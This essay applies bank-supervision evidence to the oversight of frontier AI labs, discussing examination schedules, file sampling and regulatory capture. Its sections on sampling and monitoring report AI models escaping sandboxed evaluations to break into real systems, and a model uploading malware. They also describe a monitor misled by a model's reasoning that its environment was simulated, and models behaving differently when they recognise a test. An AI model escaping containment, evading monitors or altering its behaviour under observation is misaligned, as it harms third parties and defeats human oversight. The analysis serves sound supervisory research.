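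*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed, using records from 2009 to 2014. In an average year, about 1% of individual advisers received a complaint. After the move, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to those that stayed, an increase of 30% to 40%. More clients alleged that advisers had breached their duty or misrepresented an investment, but allegations of fraud did not clearly increase.

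A rise in complaints need not mean a rise in harm, because a change of regulator can affect how much misconduct comes to light, as Reuter (2018) pointed out in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*. State officials might, for instance, have been better than the SEC at helping clients spot misconduct. Complaints should then have risen most in states with strong regulators. Instead, they rose most where regulators had few staff per adviser or paid low salaries, and at offices more than 50 miles from the regulator. They hardly rose in the states whose regulators' budgets grew fastest.

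Worse service is the most plausible explanation for the increase. Clients might also have watched their advisers more closely after the SEC left, but the increase came almost entirely from firms whose clients were mostly not wealthy, and those clients were the least likely to have heard about the change. Exactly how much service worsened is uncertain, because the SEC's workload changed at the same time and may have affected the firms that stayed under its supervision.

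These findings are a warning for states that oversee AI labs with very few staff, as New York does through DIGIT. Distance should matter less for AI labs, since most of their records are digital. Complaints would be a poorer guide to harm, because someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never find out it was bad, whereas a client can see that an investment has lost money.

### Frequency, strictness or expertise?

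Only Rezende and Wu come close to isolating the effect of examination frequency. Charoenwong and colleagues show that a regulator's resources matter, but better resources could mean more visits, better examiners or faster responses to complaints.

In the thrift case, losing the supervisors' judgement probably mattered more than having fewer examinations. Thrift examiners in the early 1980s checked the books for technical breaches and had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors could question loan values, and they could press the directors to change course. When the office moved, examinations fell by about a quarter, but almost no supervisors remained. The staff who arrived in 1986 knew little about the individual thrifts, yet they stopped the growth in risk. They also brought a wave of enforcement, so their strictness may explain part of their success. Correia and colleagues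 found that banks assigned to stricter examiners around the 2008 crisis admitted more losses and closed sooner if they failed, though they also lent less.

Expertise can make up for infrequent visits. In 1892 the United States had 41 federal examiners for nearly 3,800 national banks. They visited each bank about once a year, usually for two days. Calomiris and Carlson (2018), in *Bank Examiners' Information and Expertise and Their Role in Monitoring and Disciplining*, studied the reports on 205 banks in southern and western cities. They split each examiner's loss estimate into the part that followed from the bank's figures and the part that reflected the examiner's own judgement, for example of whether the managers were prudent. The examiners' judgement helped predict which banks would survive the financial panic of 1893, even after controlling for the figures.

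An AI supervisor with a fixed budget should therefore spend first on hiring people who can judge a lab's safeguards, and only then on more frequent visits. If examiners could only check that a lab had completed its paperwork, monthly examinations would resemble thrift examinations in 1983.

### How quickly an examination goes stale

How often supervisors need to examine a firm depends on how long the results of the last examination remain useful. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, tested this by comparing examiners' ratings of banks with forecasts of failure based on the banks' public accounts. The test is demanding because it treats a rating as stale once the latest accounts predict failure better, even if the rating still contains useful information.

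Hirtle and Lopez (1999) found that the private information from an examination helps to describe a bank's current condition for 6 to 12 quarters, and for less time when the whole industry is in difficulty. For banks with low ratings, it lasts only about 3 to 6 quarters, according to the San Francisco Fed's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* A yearly examination is thus frequent enough for a healthy bank but may not be for a weak one.

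Information about a bank lasts this long partly because its loans do. Most of the thirty-year mortgages that examiners saw last year will still be there this year. Some findings about an AI lab would last just as well. If examiners discover that too many employees can copy the model weights, that will remain true until the lab fixes it. But a finding that a model behaves safely on long tasks stops applying when the lab replaces the model or gives it new tools, which could happen in two weeks or two years.

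### How many models would appear between examinations?

A hypothetical lab releases a new model every two months, after its staff have used the model for two months. An auditor checks the lab once a year, on 31 December, as might happen under the Illinois law. The lab also sends officials a summary of the risks from its internal use of models at the end of each quarter, as New York and California normally require.

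| Model released | Days until the annual audit | Days until the next quarterly summary | Checks during internal use, before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 350 | 75 | Audit and summary |
| 15 March | 291 | 16 | None |
| 15 May | 230 | 46 | Summary |
| 15 July | 169 | 77 | Summary |
| 15 September | 107 | 15 | None |
| 15 November | 46 | 46 | Summary |

With annual audits, the lab releases six models between audits, and customers use each model for an average of 199 days before the auditor arrives. The January model may be out of service by then. With quarterly summaries, the average wait falls to 46 days, and the lab releases only one or two models between summaries. If the lab released a model every month, there would be 12 between audits and three between summaries.

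The last column matters more for prudential supervision, which has to cover the months of internal use. The audit falls within those months for only one of the six models. Quarterly summaries fall within them for four, missing the March and September models, and give only the lab's own account.

Examining the lab more often would achieve little if it took as long to fix problems as the largest New York banks did, because it would release another eight models in that time.

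### Fixed dates, triggers and data feeds

Supervisors could instead examine a lab when something changes, or have it send them data continuously. Suppose that on 3 April the same lab lets its internal agents alter the code that monitors them, without changing the model. The annual audit is 272 days away and the next quarterly summary is 88 days away. If each release triggers an examination, examiners will arrive around 15 May, but they will be testing a new model and may not ask what the agents can do inside the lab. If a change in permissions triggers an examination, they could arrive within days, provided the lab reports the change. A data feed could alert them the same day if it includes permissions.

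Fixed examinations don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. They are well suited to catching slow changes, such as a security team that loses a few people every month, and they let supervisors compare all the labs at the same point in the year. Their weakness is that a firm can prepare for them. Some historians suspected that banks in the 1890s tidied up their balance sheets when they heard an examiner was in town. Calomiris and Carlson looked for this in the banks' cash holdings, where it should have been easiest to see, and found no sign of it. A lab could prepare more easily than a bank, by suspending its riskiest agents for a week. Examiners should therefore ask for logs that date from well before the visit, for days they choose themselves.

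What triggers an examination also matters. At the start of a large training run there is no model to test yet, but examiners can check who will have access to the weights and which tests the lab has planned. A release is the natural time to check how a product affects customers, though by then the lab's staff may have relied on the model for months. The start of internal use is probably the best single trigger for prudential supervision, because examiners can test the model before the lab has built much of its work around it.

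A lab would have some control over any trigger for an examination. If the law refers to "a new model", the lab can call a major change an update. Defining triggers by what has changed would be safer, such as a large amount of further training, access to a new tool, wider permissions or a doubling in the number of agents. Periodic examinations could then check the lab's records for changes it should have reported.

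Data feeds are the fastest of the three, and some evidence suggests they can change what firms do. Brazil's central bank uses software to monitor banks for signs of trouble. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that after the central bank acted on these signs, the banks concerned revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports and lent less to weak borrowers. They attribute this to "moral suasion", meaning pressure from supervisors without a formal penalty. This suggests that a feed works best when firms know a person will follow it up.

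Feeds also leave out much of what examiners learn in person. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) predicted American bank ratings from public data with 70% to 80% accuracy. Examiners who worked off site, or more than 50 miles from the bank, gave ratings closer to the predictions. Examiners on site apparently found things missing from the public data. A supervisor would get better data from a lab than the public does, but a count of alerts still wouldn't show that engineers had stopped reading them.

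These methods can cover each other's weaknesses. An unusual reading in a data feed can trigger an examination, and a yearly visit can check whether the feed is measuring the right things.

### What more examinations would cost

US bank regulators devoted more than 10,000 people and $2 billion a year to supervision and related work around 2010, according to Rezende and Wu. AI supervision would need far fewer people. Suppose five frontier labs each release six models a year, and six examiners need three weeks to examine each model when internal use begins. The 30 examinations would take 540 person-weeks, or 12 full-time examiners working 45 weeks a year. A second examination of the same length at release would double that to 24. Both figures are well below the 105 people that dedicated teams on the New York model would need.

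But 12 examiners could handle only two labs at once, and competing labs may well release models at about the same time. If three labs began using new models in the same week, one would have to wait or go ahead without an examination. A supervisor that relied on triggers would therefore need spare staff, who could do the yearly examinations in quieter weeks.

The main burden on the lab might be delay. A three-week examination would fit within two months of internal use without holding up a release. If examiners started only when the lab was ready to release, six examinations a year would add 18 weeks of waiting. Labs would also have to take engineers off other work to answer questions, and some of those engineers might run the safeguards.

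Evidence from banks suggests supervision can burden firms less than they fear. The study by Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision did not noticeably reduce growth or profits. Bisetti (2023) found that when the Federal Reserve reduced its supervision of some banks, their market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity, compared with other banks. Shareholders seem to have thought the supervision was worth having. This finding applies poorly to AI labs. A bank that makes fewer bad loans keeps the money it would have lost, but most of the people a lab might harm are outsiders. The lab would therefore bear the burden of an examination and get only part of the benefit.

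Supervisors can limit the cost of examinations by examining some labs less often than others. Under American law, a bank that loses its good rating can no longer go 18 months between examinations, which makes sense because information about weak banks goes out of date faster. Similarly, an AI supervisor could examine a lab yearly if it reports changes promptly and fixes problems on time, and much more often if its fixes are overdue.

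## What can supervisors learn from a sample of files?

If examiners pick a few hundred of a firm's files at random, the sample will almost certainly include a fault that affects one customer in twenty, but will probably miss one that affects one in ten thousand. AI labs handle so many conversations and agent runs that even the rarer fault could harm many people.

### How many files are enough?

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of all files. Each file picked at random has a chance of 1 − p of being free of it. If the files are independent of each other, the chance that all n files in a sample are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one has the fault is therefore:

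1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of files contain a fault, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For rarer faults, examiners need about 3/p files for the same chance, where p is the share of files with the fault. The chance that a sample of n files includes no faulty ones is (1 − p)^n. This must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is very close to −p when p is small.

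| How common the fault is | Files for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time at ten minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 500,000 hours |

The total number of files hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. If examiners read 300 conversations, they learn as much about a service that handles a billion as about one that handles a million.

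If examiners read n files and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean files, the rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost a million faulty conversations a month in a service that handles 100 million. If they find one faulty file in 300, they know the fault exists, but its true rate could be anywhere from under 0.01% to nearly 2%.

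A small random sample of files could easily have detected Britain's pension scandal. If firms did mis-sell 1.5 million of about 8 million personal pensions, the rate was almost 19%, and examiners could have been 95% sure of including a case by drawing 15 files at random from across the industry. Some chatbot faults are far rarer. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About one in 1,300 involved "reality distortion", in which users believe false information from the model, and about one in 6,000 involved "action distortion", in which users carry out a decision exactly as the model scripted it. To be 95% sure of including a case, examiners would need about 3,900 random conversations for reality distortion and about 18,000 for action distortion.

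### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

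If the doctors found no errors in 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%. If they found none in 500, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

But Nolla can advance without a perfect record. Its targets include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve each move in writing. If doctors disagreed with five prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. Nolla could also meet the target for adverse events just because the sample was small. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among 100 patients and a 61% chance among 500. Such evidence may be acceptable for mild acne, which the company chose partly because treatment is low-risk, but it would be a poor basis for letting an AI prescribe heart drugs.

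In the third stage, each bad prescription has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a reviewer. Suppose the system issues 5,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. The chance that reviewers see at least one of these mistakes is 41% in one month and 79% over three months. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the rest, but only those with effects that patients notice.

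Doctors, not state officials, read these files. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company sends the state monthly reports on matters such as how many patients it has served and their outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share data with the state, and with outside auditors the office has vetted, so that they can validate the results. To get an independent error rate, officials could have such an auditor draw a sample of files and pay different doctors to read it.

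### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic faced a much rarer fault in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. In these evaluations, Claude tries to break into a made-up organisation's computers in an environment meant to have no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

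Examiners who read 300 of those runs at random would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. (The 3/p shortcut gives about 70,000. It overshoots here because the sample is such a large part of the pool.)

Anthropic used AI agents to search the runs and had identified three incidents by the day after the search began. In August, it found another set of transcripts, from runs with internet access, that the agents had missed, and these included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A random sample of 300 transcripts from that pool would have had about one chance in 230,000 of including an affected run.

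### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that files are independent, but faults often come in clusters. Suppose examiners read 300 conversations, ten from each of 30 users, and a fault affects every conversation of one user in 100. If the examiners treat the 300 files as independent, the formula gives a 95% chance that the sample includes a faulty conversation. But they have sampled only 30 users, so the chance is 26%. Faults can also cluster by adviser, app or type of task. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were repeats of a single evaluation, and all four attacked the same company. Examiners should therefore spread a sample across users and tasks, even though it is easier to collect many files from a few of them.

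The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a fault when they read it. If they notice only half of the faulty files, they need twice as many files to have the same chance of finding one. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how much results can depend on the reviewer. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which doctors review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In the first months, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew, but agreement rose to 97% after a second doctor's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The second review therefore reduced the apparent error rate from 9% to 3%, which would turn a fail into a pass under a 95% pass mark like Nolla's.

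Two people who read the same conversation between a chatbot and a lonely teenager might disagree much more often than two doctors reviewing the same file, because doctors have similar training. A supervisor of AI labs should therefore have two reviewers read some of the same files, and it should publish how often they disagree.

Behaviour can also change when somebody is watching. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic said at launch that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. That may not measure quite the same thing as the 91% from live use, but the gap is a good reason to sample real cases and not rely on a company's own tests. It is hard to predict whether AI models will behave better or worse when tested. Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. But when Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, models took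 severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated at least part of the situation as fake.

Files from ordinary use avoid much of this problem, because neither the model nor the lab's staff had information about which ones an examiner would later choose.

Sampling doesn't help if the faulty files are missing from the pool. Anthropic's first search overlooked a whole set of transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much bigger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, certain safety classifiers, programs that scan conversations for dangerous content, did not run on about 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and some 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so reviewers had no record of what the classifiers would have flagged. An examiner who sampled from the lab's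 list of flagged conversations would have seen no sign of the problem. Before drawing a sample, examiners should compare the lab's list of files with a separate record, such as its computing bills.

### Choosing files by risk

Examiners are more likely to find problems if they sample where they expect them. If a chatbot handles a million conversations in a month and encourages self-harm in 100 of them, a random sample of 300 conversations has only a 3% chance of including any of the 100. But if the user mentions feeling hopeless in 20,000 of the conversations, and 80 of the 100 bad ones are among these, drawing all 300 from that group raises the chance to 70%.

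But they would never see the other 20, which might occur in role-play where the user says nothing about feeling hopeless. They also couldn't estimate how common the fault is across the service unless they sampled the remaining 980,000 conversations and weighted the results.

Risk-based sampling depends on good clues, usually complaints. Complaints would not have helped with Anthropic's incidents, because the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic used a better clue to decide what to search, which was whether a run might have had internet access.

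It makes sense to keep part of any sample random. If examiners chose 200 conversations by risk and 100 at random, the random part would have a 95% chance of including an example of any fault that affected at least 3% of conversations, even if nobody had thought to look for it.

### Having software read every file

Software can read all million conversations, which no team of examiners could do, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose a program catches 95 of the 100 bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 10,094 conversations, of which 9,999 are harmless, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

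The program would still be very useful. If examiners read 300 flagged conversations chosen at random, they would have a 94% chance of finding at least one bad one, compared with 3% if they chose the 300 without the program. One person could read all 10,094 flagged conversations in about a year of full-time work.

False alarms are less of a burden when the problem is common. Doctronic's AI refers 28% of renewal requests to doctors, and ICT&health reports that the doctors considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. Anthropic's wider search was for a much rarer problem. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken more than 850 people a year, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The conclusion that there were no other incidents as serious therefore depends on Claude's ability to recognise one in records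 of its own behaviour.

That ability is uneven. Anthropic later tested whether a monitoring system based on one of its models would have caught the incidents. In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated as true the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

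Hiding the reasoning from the monitor won't work in every case, though. In another incident, the monitor caught an unreleased research model mainly because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. It would make sense to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the runs where the results differ.

Making a monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked each of the three incidents the company first reported, but Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they flag too much. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers could identify hacking, which was the assigned task, but not when it became dangerous.

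METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic about monitoring. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all five, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Monitoring might still have missed some, since a monitor with the full transcript would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. METR's conclusion also holds only if agents leave their logs intact.

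A supervisor would need its own evidence of how much a lab's software misses. Reading a sample of the files the software didn't flag would be almost useless. In the example above, only five of those 989,906 conversations are bad, so a random sample of 300 would have a 0.15% chance of including one. Examiners would learn more by planting 100 realistic bad conversations and counting how many the software catches.

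### What inspectors achieved at banks

Evidence from banks suggests that inspections can get firms to correct their records. In their review, Correia and colleagues describe a study by Passalacqua and colleagues (2021), which found that Italian banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing after unexpected examinations. In Portugal, Bonfim and colleagues (2023) found that on-site inspections reduced banks' incentives to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because lenders keep extending their credit.

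Correia and colleagues found something similar in the United States. Right after an examination, banks became much more likely to revise accounts they had already submitted, especially if the banks were in trouble. These revisions could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

These findings don't separate the effect of reading files from that of the rest of an inspection, such as meetings with managers. But inspectors would struggle to dispute how a bank had classified a loan without looking at the loan. The Italian result also suggests that surprise visits can work.

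Loans are easier to sample than agent runs. Bad loans are fairly common, at about 1% of lending in the American data that Rezende and Wu used. Examiners can also start with the largest loans, because a bank stands to lose the most on those. Agent runs have no comparable feature that shows which one will do the most damage. For example, the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software began as a routine exercise.

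### Which harms can a sample find?

A sample is best at finding harms that are fairly common and visible in a single file. At an AI lab these might include wrong answers to routine medical questions, agents that report work they haven't done, and protections for minors that fail one time in ten. Most of these are matters for conduct supervision, and a few hundred files per examination should be enough to find them. Human readers could find faults as rare as about one in 10,000, but it would take them 5,000 hours, which is a year's work for almost three people.

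Some harms are common but do not show up in any one file. A chatbot might recommend one lender slightly too often, or a criminal might divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks across fifty accounts. A reviewer could read every conversation and pass them all. Examiners would have to compare thousands of answers to the same question to detect the bias, and the lab would have to link the fifty accounts to find the criminal.

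Sampling is least useful against the dangers that matter most to a prudential supervisor, such as an agent breaking out of its environment, because a single case may be a disaster and examiners would read about it only afterwards. Examiners are more likely to catch these dangers in time if they look for the conditions that make such a case possible. Claude broke into real systems in only seven runs, but the open internet connection that allowed this was a fault in the evaluation environment and probably affected many more runs. Examiners who sampled a few runs from each environment and checked whether the model could reach the internet might have found the fault before any model used it.

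## Which model is more exposed to regulatory capture?

Prudential supervision is probably more exposed to capture by the firms it oversees, because its officials spend longer with each firm, work mostly in secret and rely more on judgement. Conduct supervision has more public checks, but US political leaders appear to have cut it more deeply than prudential supervision in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from banks, and very little of it is direct evidence of capture.

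Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report on the OCC, adds the condition that the firms' own actions must have caused this. The condition distinguishes capture from leniency caused by inexperience, lack of money or an elected government's preference for lighter oversight.

### Jobs, shared outlook and politics

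Firms can capture a supervisor by material, cultural or political routes. The material route is jobs and money. A supervisor who hopes to work for a bank may avoid upsetting it, and an agency funded by fees may want to keep the firms that pay them. The cultural route is regular contact. Supervisors who meet the same able, well-paid people every week may come to see problems as those people do, even without any reward. In the political route, firms bypass the supervisors and persuade legislators or the agency's leaders to cut staff, narrow powers or call off examiners.

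| Feature | Route it opens | Prudential supervision | Conduct supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that stay with one firm | Cultural and material | Normal at the largest banks | Less common; most examiners visit for a few weeks |
| Secrecy | All three | Plans, findings and ratings are confidential | Examinations are confidential, but complaints, redress and penalties are often public |
| Discretion | Material and cultural | Wide, especially on the quality of management | Usually narrower, because examiners apply legal tests to individual cases |
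| Few firms | Material and political | A handful of very large banks | Often hundreds or thousands of firms |
| Dispersed victims | Political | The public, who rarely know about a danger in advance | Customers, who may each lose little but can complain |

Discretion makes bias harder to detect. Beyhaghi and colleagues attributed 20% to 30% of the variation in bank ratings to the examiner rather than to public data about the bank. In a discussion of that work, Tomy points out that this share also includes random noise and anything the statistical model left out. It also includes private information that the examiner was right to use. An outsider who saw a surprisingly good rating could not tell whether bias or one of these other factors explained it.

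A second official can check a conduct supervisor's work by rereading the same loan files or chatbot conversations, but would find it harder to check a prudential supervisor's judgement that a lab's managers take security seriously.

### Two examiners, one bank

The best evidence that supervisors apply the same rules differently comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), which compares the CAMELS ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same American banks between 1996 and 2010. Many banks have both supervisors, and since the 1990s the two have taken turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither supervisor should systematically examine banks when they are in worse shape.

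Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. While a federal supervisor was in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests they expected those examiners to be stricter.

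The state supervisors' leniency seems to have been harmful. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in serious trouble if its federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. The study doesn't prove that leniency caused the trouble, though it did rule out the simpler explanation that supervisors disagree more about complicated banks.

The local economy had the strongest influence on the states' leniency. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about half, presumably because state officials feared for local jobs and credit. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the difference.

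State supervisors disputed these results. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that one of their main objections was that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, whose examiners compared well in the findings. That is a fair reason for caution, but the fixed schedule makes the basic comparison hard to dismiss.

Most of this is not capture in GAO's sense. A state official who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may be making a mistake, but the bank needn't have done anything to cause it. The gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger, which looks more like capture because larger banks pay state supervisors higher fees, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, and Agarwal and colleagues could not tell which of these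 explained the wider gap.

Concern for the local economy could easily affect the supervision of AI. California gains jobs and tax revenue from the frontier labs based there, and its officials might hesitate to delay a model that a large local employer depended on. A national supervisor could have the same bias if most frontier labs were in its country and its government saw them as a strategic advantage. A supervisor of AI labs would also find its bias much harder to measure, because with five labs and one rating a year for each, it would need decades to collect enough ratings for a comparison like this one.

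### Do supervisors go easy on future employers?

People often blame weak supervision on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and industry. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators joining firms they have regulated. If supervisors trade leniency for jobs, we would expect fewer of them to move to industry when their agency is strict.

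Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found the opposite. They collected the career histories of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site, and compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was heavier, more regulators left for the private sector and more people joined the regulators.

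A plausible explanation is that banks under pressure need people who understand the rules. This is fairly benign, but it gives regulators a different bad incentive, to make rules complicated so that their knowledge is worth more. Lucca and colleagues call their test "naïve to some extent". The caveat is warranted because the test compares whole agencies and could miss an examiner who softened one report for one future employer.

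*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) looked at the firms that hire former regulators. It found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience at each financial firm rose 24% between 2001 and 2015, and that former regulators earned a salary premium. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire. Investors evidently valued these people, but may have done so for either their skill or the favours they could obtain.

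The changes after these hires fit the skill explanation better. In the quarter after a firm hired an executive from its own regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average level. The firm also tended to reduce its borrowing. Nothing similar happened when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or one from an agency that didn't regulate it. Shive and Forster found little evidence that fines or enforcement eased in the two years before or after a hire.

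Most of these effects were stronger for hires from the three prudential agencies than for hires from agencies that mainly police markets. Firms therefore seem to hire former prudential supervisors to reduce risk. This offers only some reassurance about prudential supervision, because the study could count only public enforcement, and prudential supervisors do most of their work through confidential findings. An examiner who wanted to favour a bank would probably leave out a finding, and that omission would not appear in the data.

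There is also some evidence from conduct supervision. Treasury & Risk's *SEC’s Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) summarises a study in which the prospect of a private-sector job made SEC lawyers enforce the law harder. Winning a difficult public case shows law firms what a lawyer can do, whereas a bank examiner whose best work is a confidential letter has no such public record and may depend more on the good opinion of the bank's managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues against treating the revolving door as a single practice.

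Given these studies, it is unlikely that supervisors routinely trade leniency for jobs, though some may. The studies provide little evidence about cultural capture, which can affect even examiners who never leave for industry.

### What GAO found at the OCC

GAO studied the OCC, whose large-bank division had about 720 examiners for 20 banks in 2018. The examiners worked in teams assigned to particular banks, often in the banks' offices. GAO interviewed 69 of the division's staff and reviewed documents from three examinations.

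It found that the OCC was vulnerable to capture in many ways. Examination teams didn't have to record the internal discussions that led them to issue or drop a finding, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If a senior official had removed a finding to please a bank, a later reviewer might not have known it ever existed. The OCC also relied on employees to tell their supervisors about conflicts of interest, and didn't check its own records when assigning them to a bank.

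Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees reported that they were leaving for a bank or its parent company. Fifty-nine of them had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them. When examiners join a bank they recently examined, the OCC is supposed to have someone else review their work for signs of bias. It carried out 16 of these reviews, one of which noted a possible ethics violation, and did not do three others that its procedures seemed to require.

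Until 2013, the OCC's vision statement included the goal of helping national banks "compete effectively" with other financial firms, one sign of cultural influence. The OCC dropped the goal after outside reviewers questioned it.

None of this proves that banks had captured the OCC. GAO examined the agency's defences against capture, not whether its decisions were right, and a missing record is equally consistent with an honest decision. But without adequate records, the OCC can't show that it is independent. The OCC initially disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations but has since carried out seven of the nine, according to GAO's online recommendation tracker. Examiners must now record why they dropped a proposed finding. As of October 2024, the OCC still had no system for checking conflicts of interest when staffing examinations.

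Other bank regulators also had gaps in their safeguards against capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its framework for managing risks such as capture. Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020) describes GAO's finding that the FDIC had no process for recording where departing employees went to work. GAO's reports covered bank regulators, so they don't show whether conduct agencies kept better records.

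### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Political leaders can weaken supervision without making any examiner less independent. The Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%, and the CFPB has lost almost 40% of its whole workforce. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but the CFPB's examinations seem to have been affected more, with fewer than 70 planned for 2026.

Part of the reason may be that federal law sets a minimum frequency for bank examinations, while the CFPB chooses which firms to examine, so its leaders can cut back on examinations much more easily. If legislators want the supervision of AI labs to survive a change of government, they should write a minimum frequency into the law.

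These cuts are a change of policy and show how quickly political leaders can weaken either model, but they don't by themselves establish capture. An elected government may decide that supervision costs more than it is worth, and banks' approval of that decision doesn't mean they caused it. Showing capture would require evidence that firms obtained the cuts through lobbying, donations or promises of jobs, and that the public was worse off.

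Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders take a light-touch approach or cut its resources sharply. But he notes that the lapses before the three large bank failures of 2023 went on for years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. So changing the leaders would not have been enough.

### Why AI labs could capture a supervisor more easily

Pay is the most obvious problem. Wills warns that the gap between private and government salaries makes capture a particular risk, and labs would want to hire good AI examiners. The benign findings about banks may partly apply to AI labs, because a former official could help a lab improve its safeguards. But bank examiners can find work at thousands of banks, while a specialist in frontier models has only a few potential employers and may examine all of them during one career.

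Supervisors would also depend on the labs for knowledge. If a monitoring system misses a dangerous agent run and the lab's engineers say the failure was harmless, a supervisor that can't run the model or test the monitor has little choice but to believe them. This dependence favours the lab even without bribery. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry already has extensive influence over American debates about regulating general-purpose AI. By the first examination, an official may therefore have already absorbed the labs' view of which risks matter.

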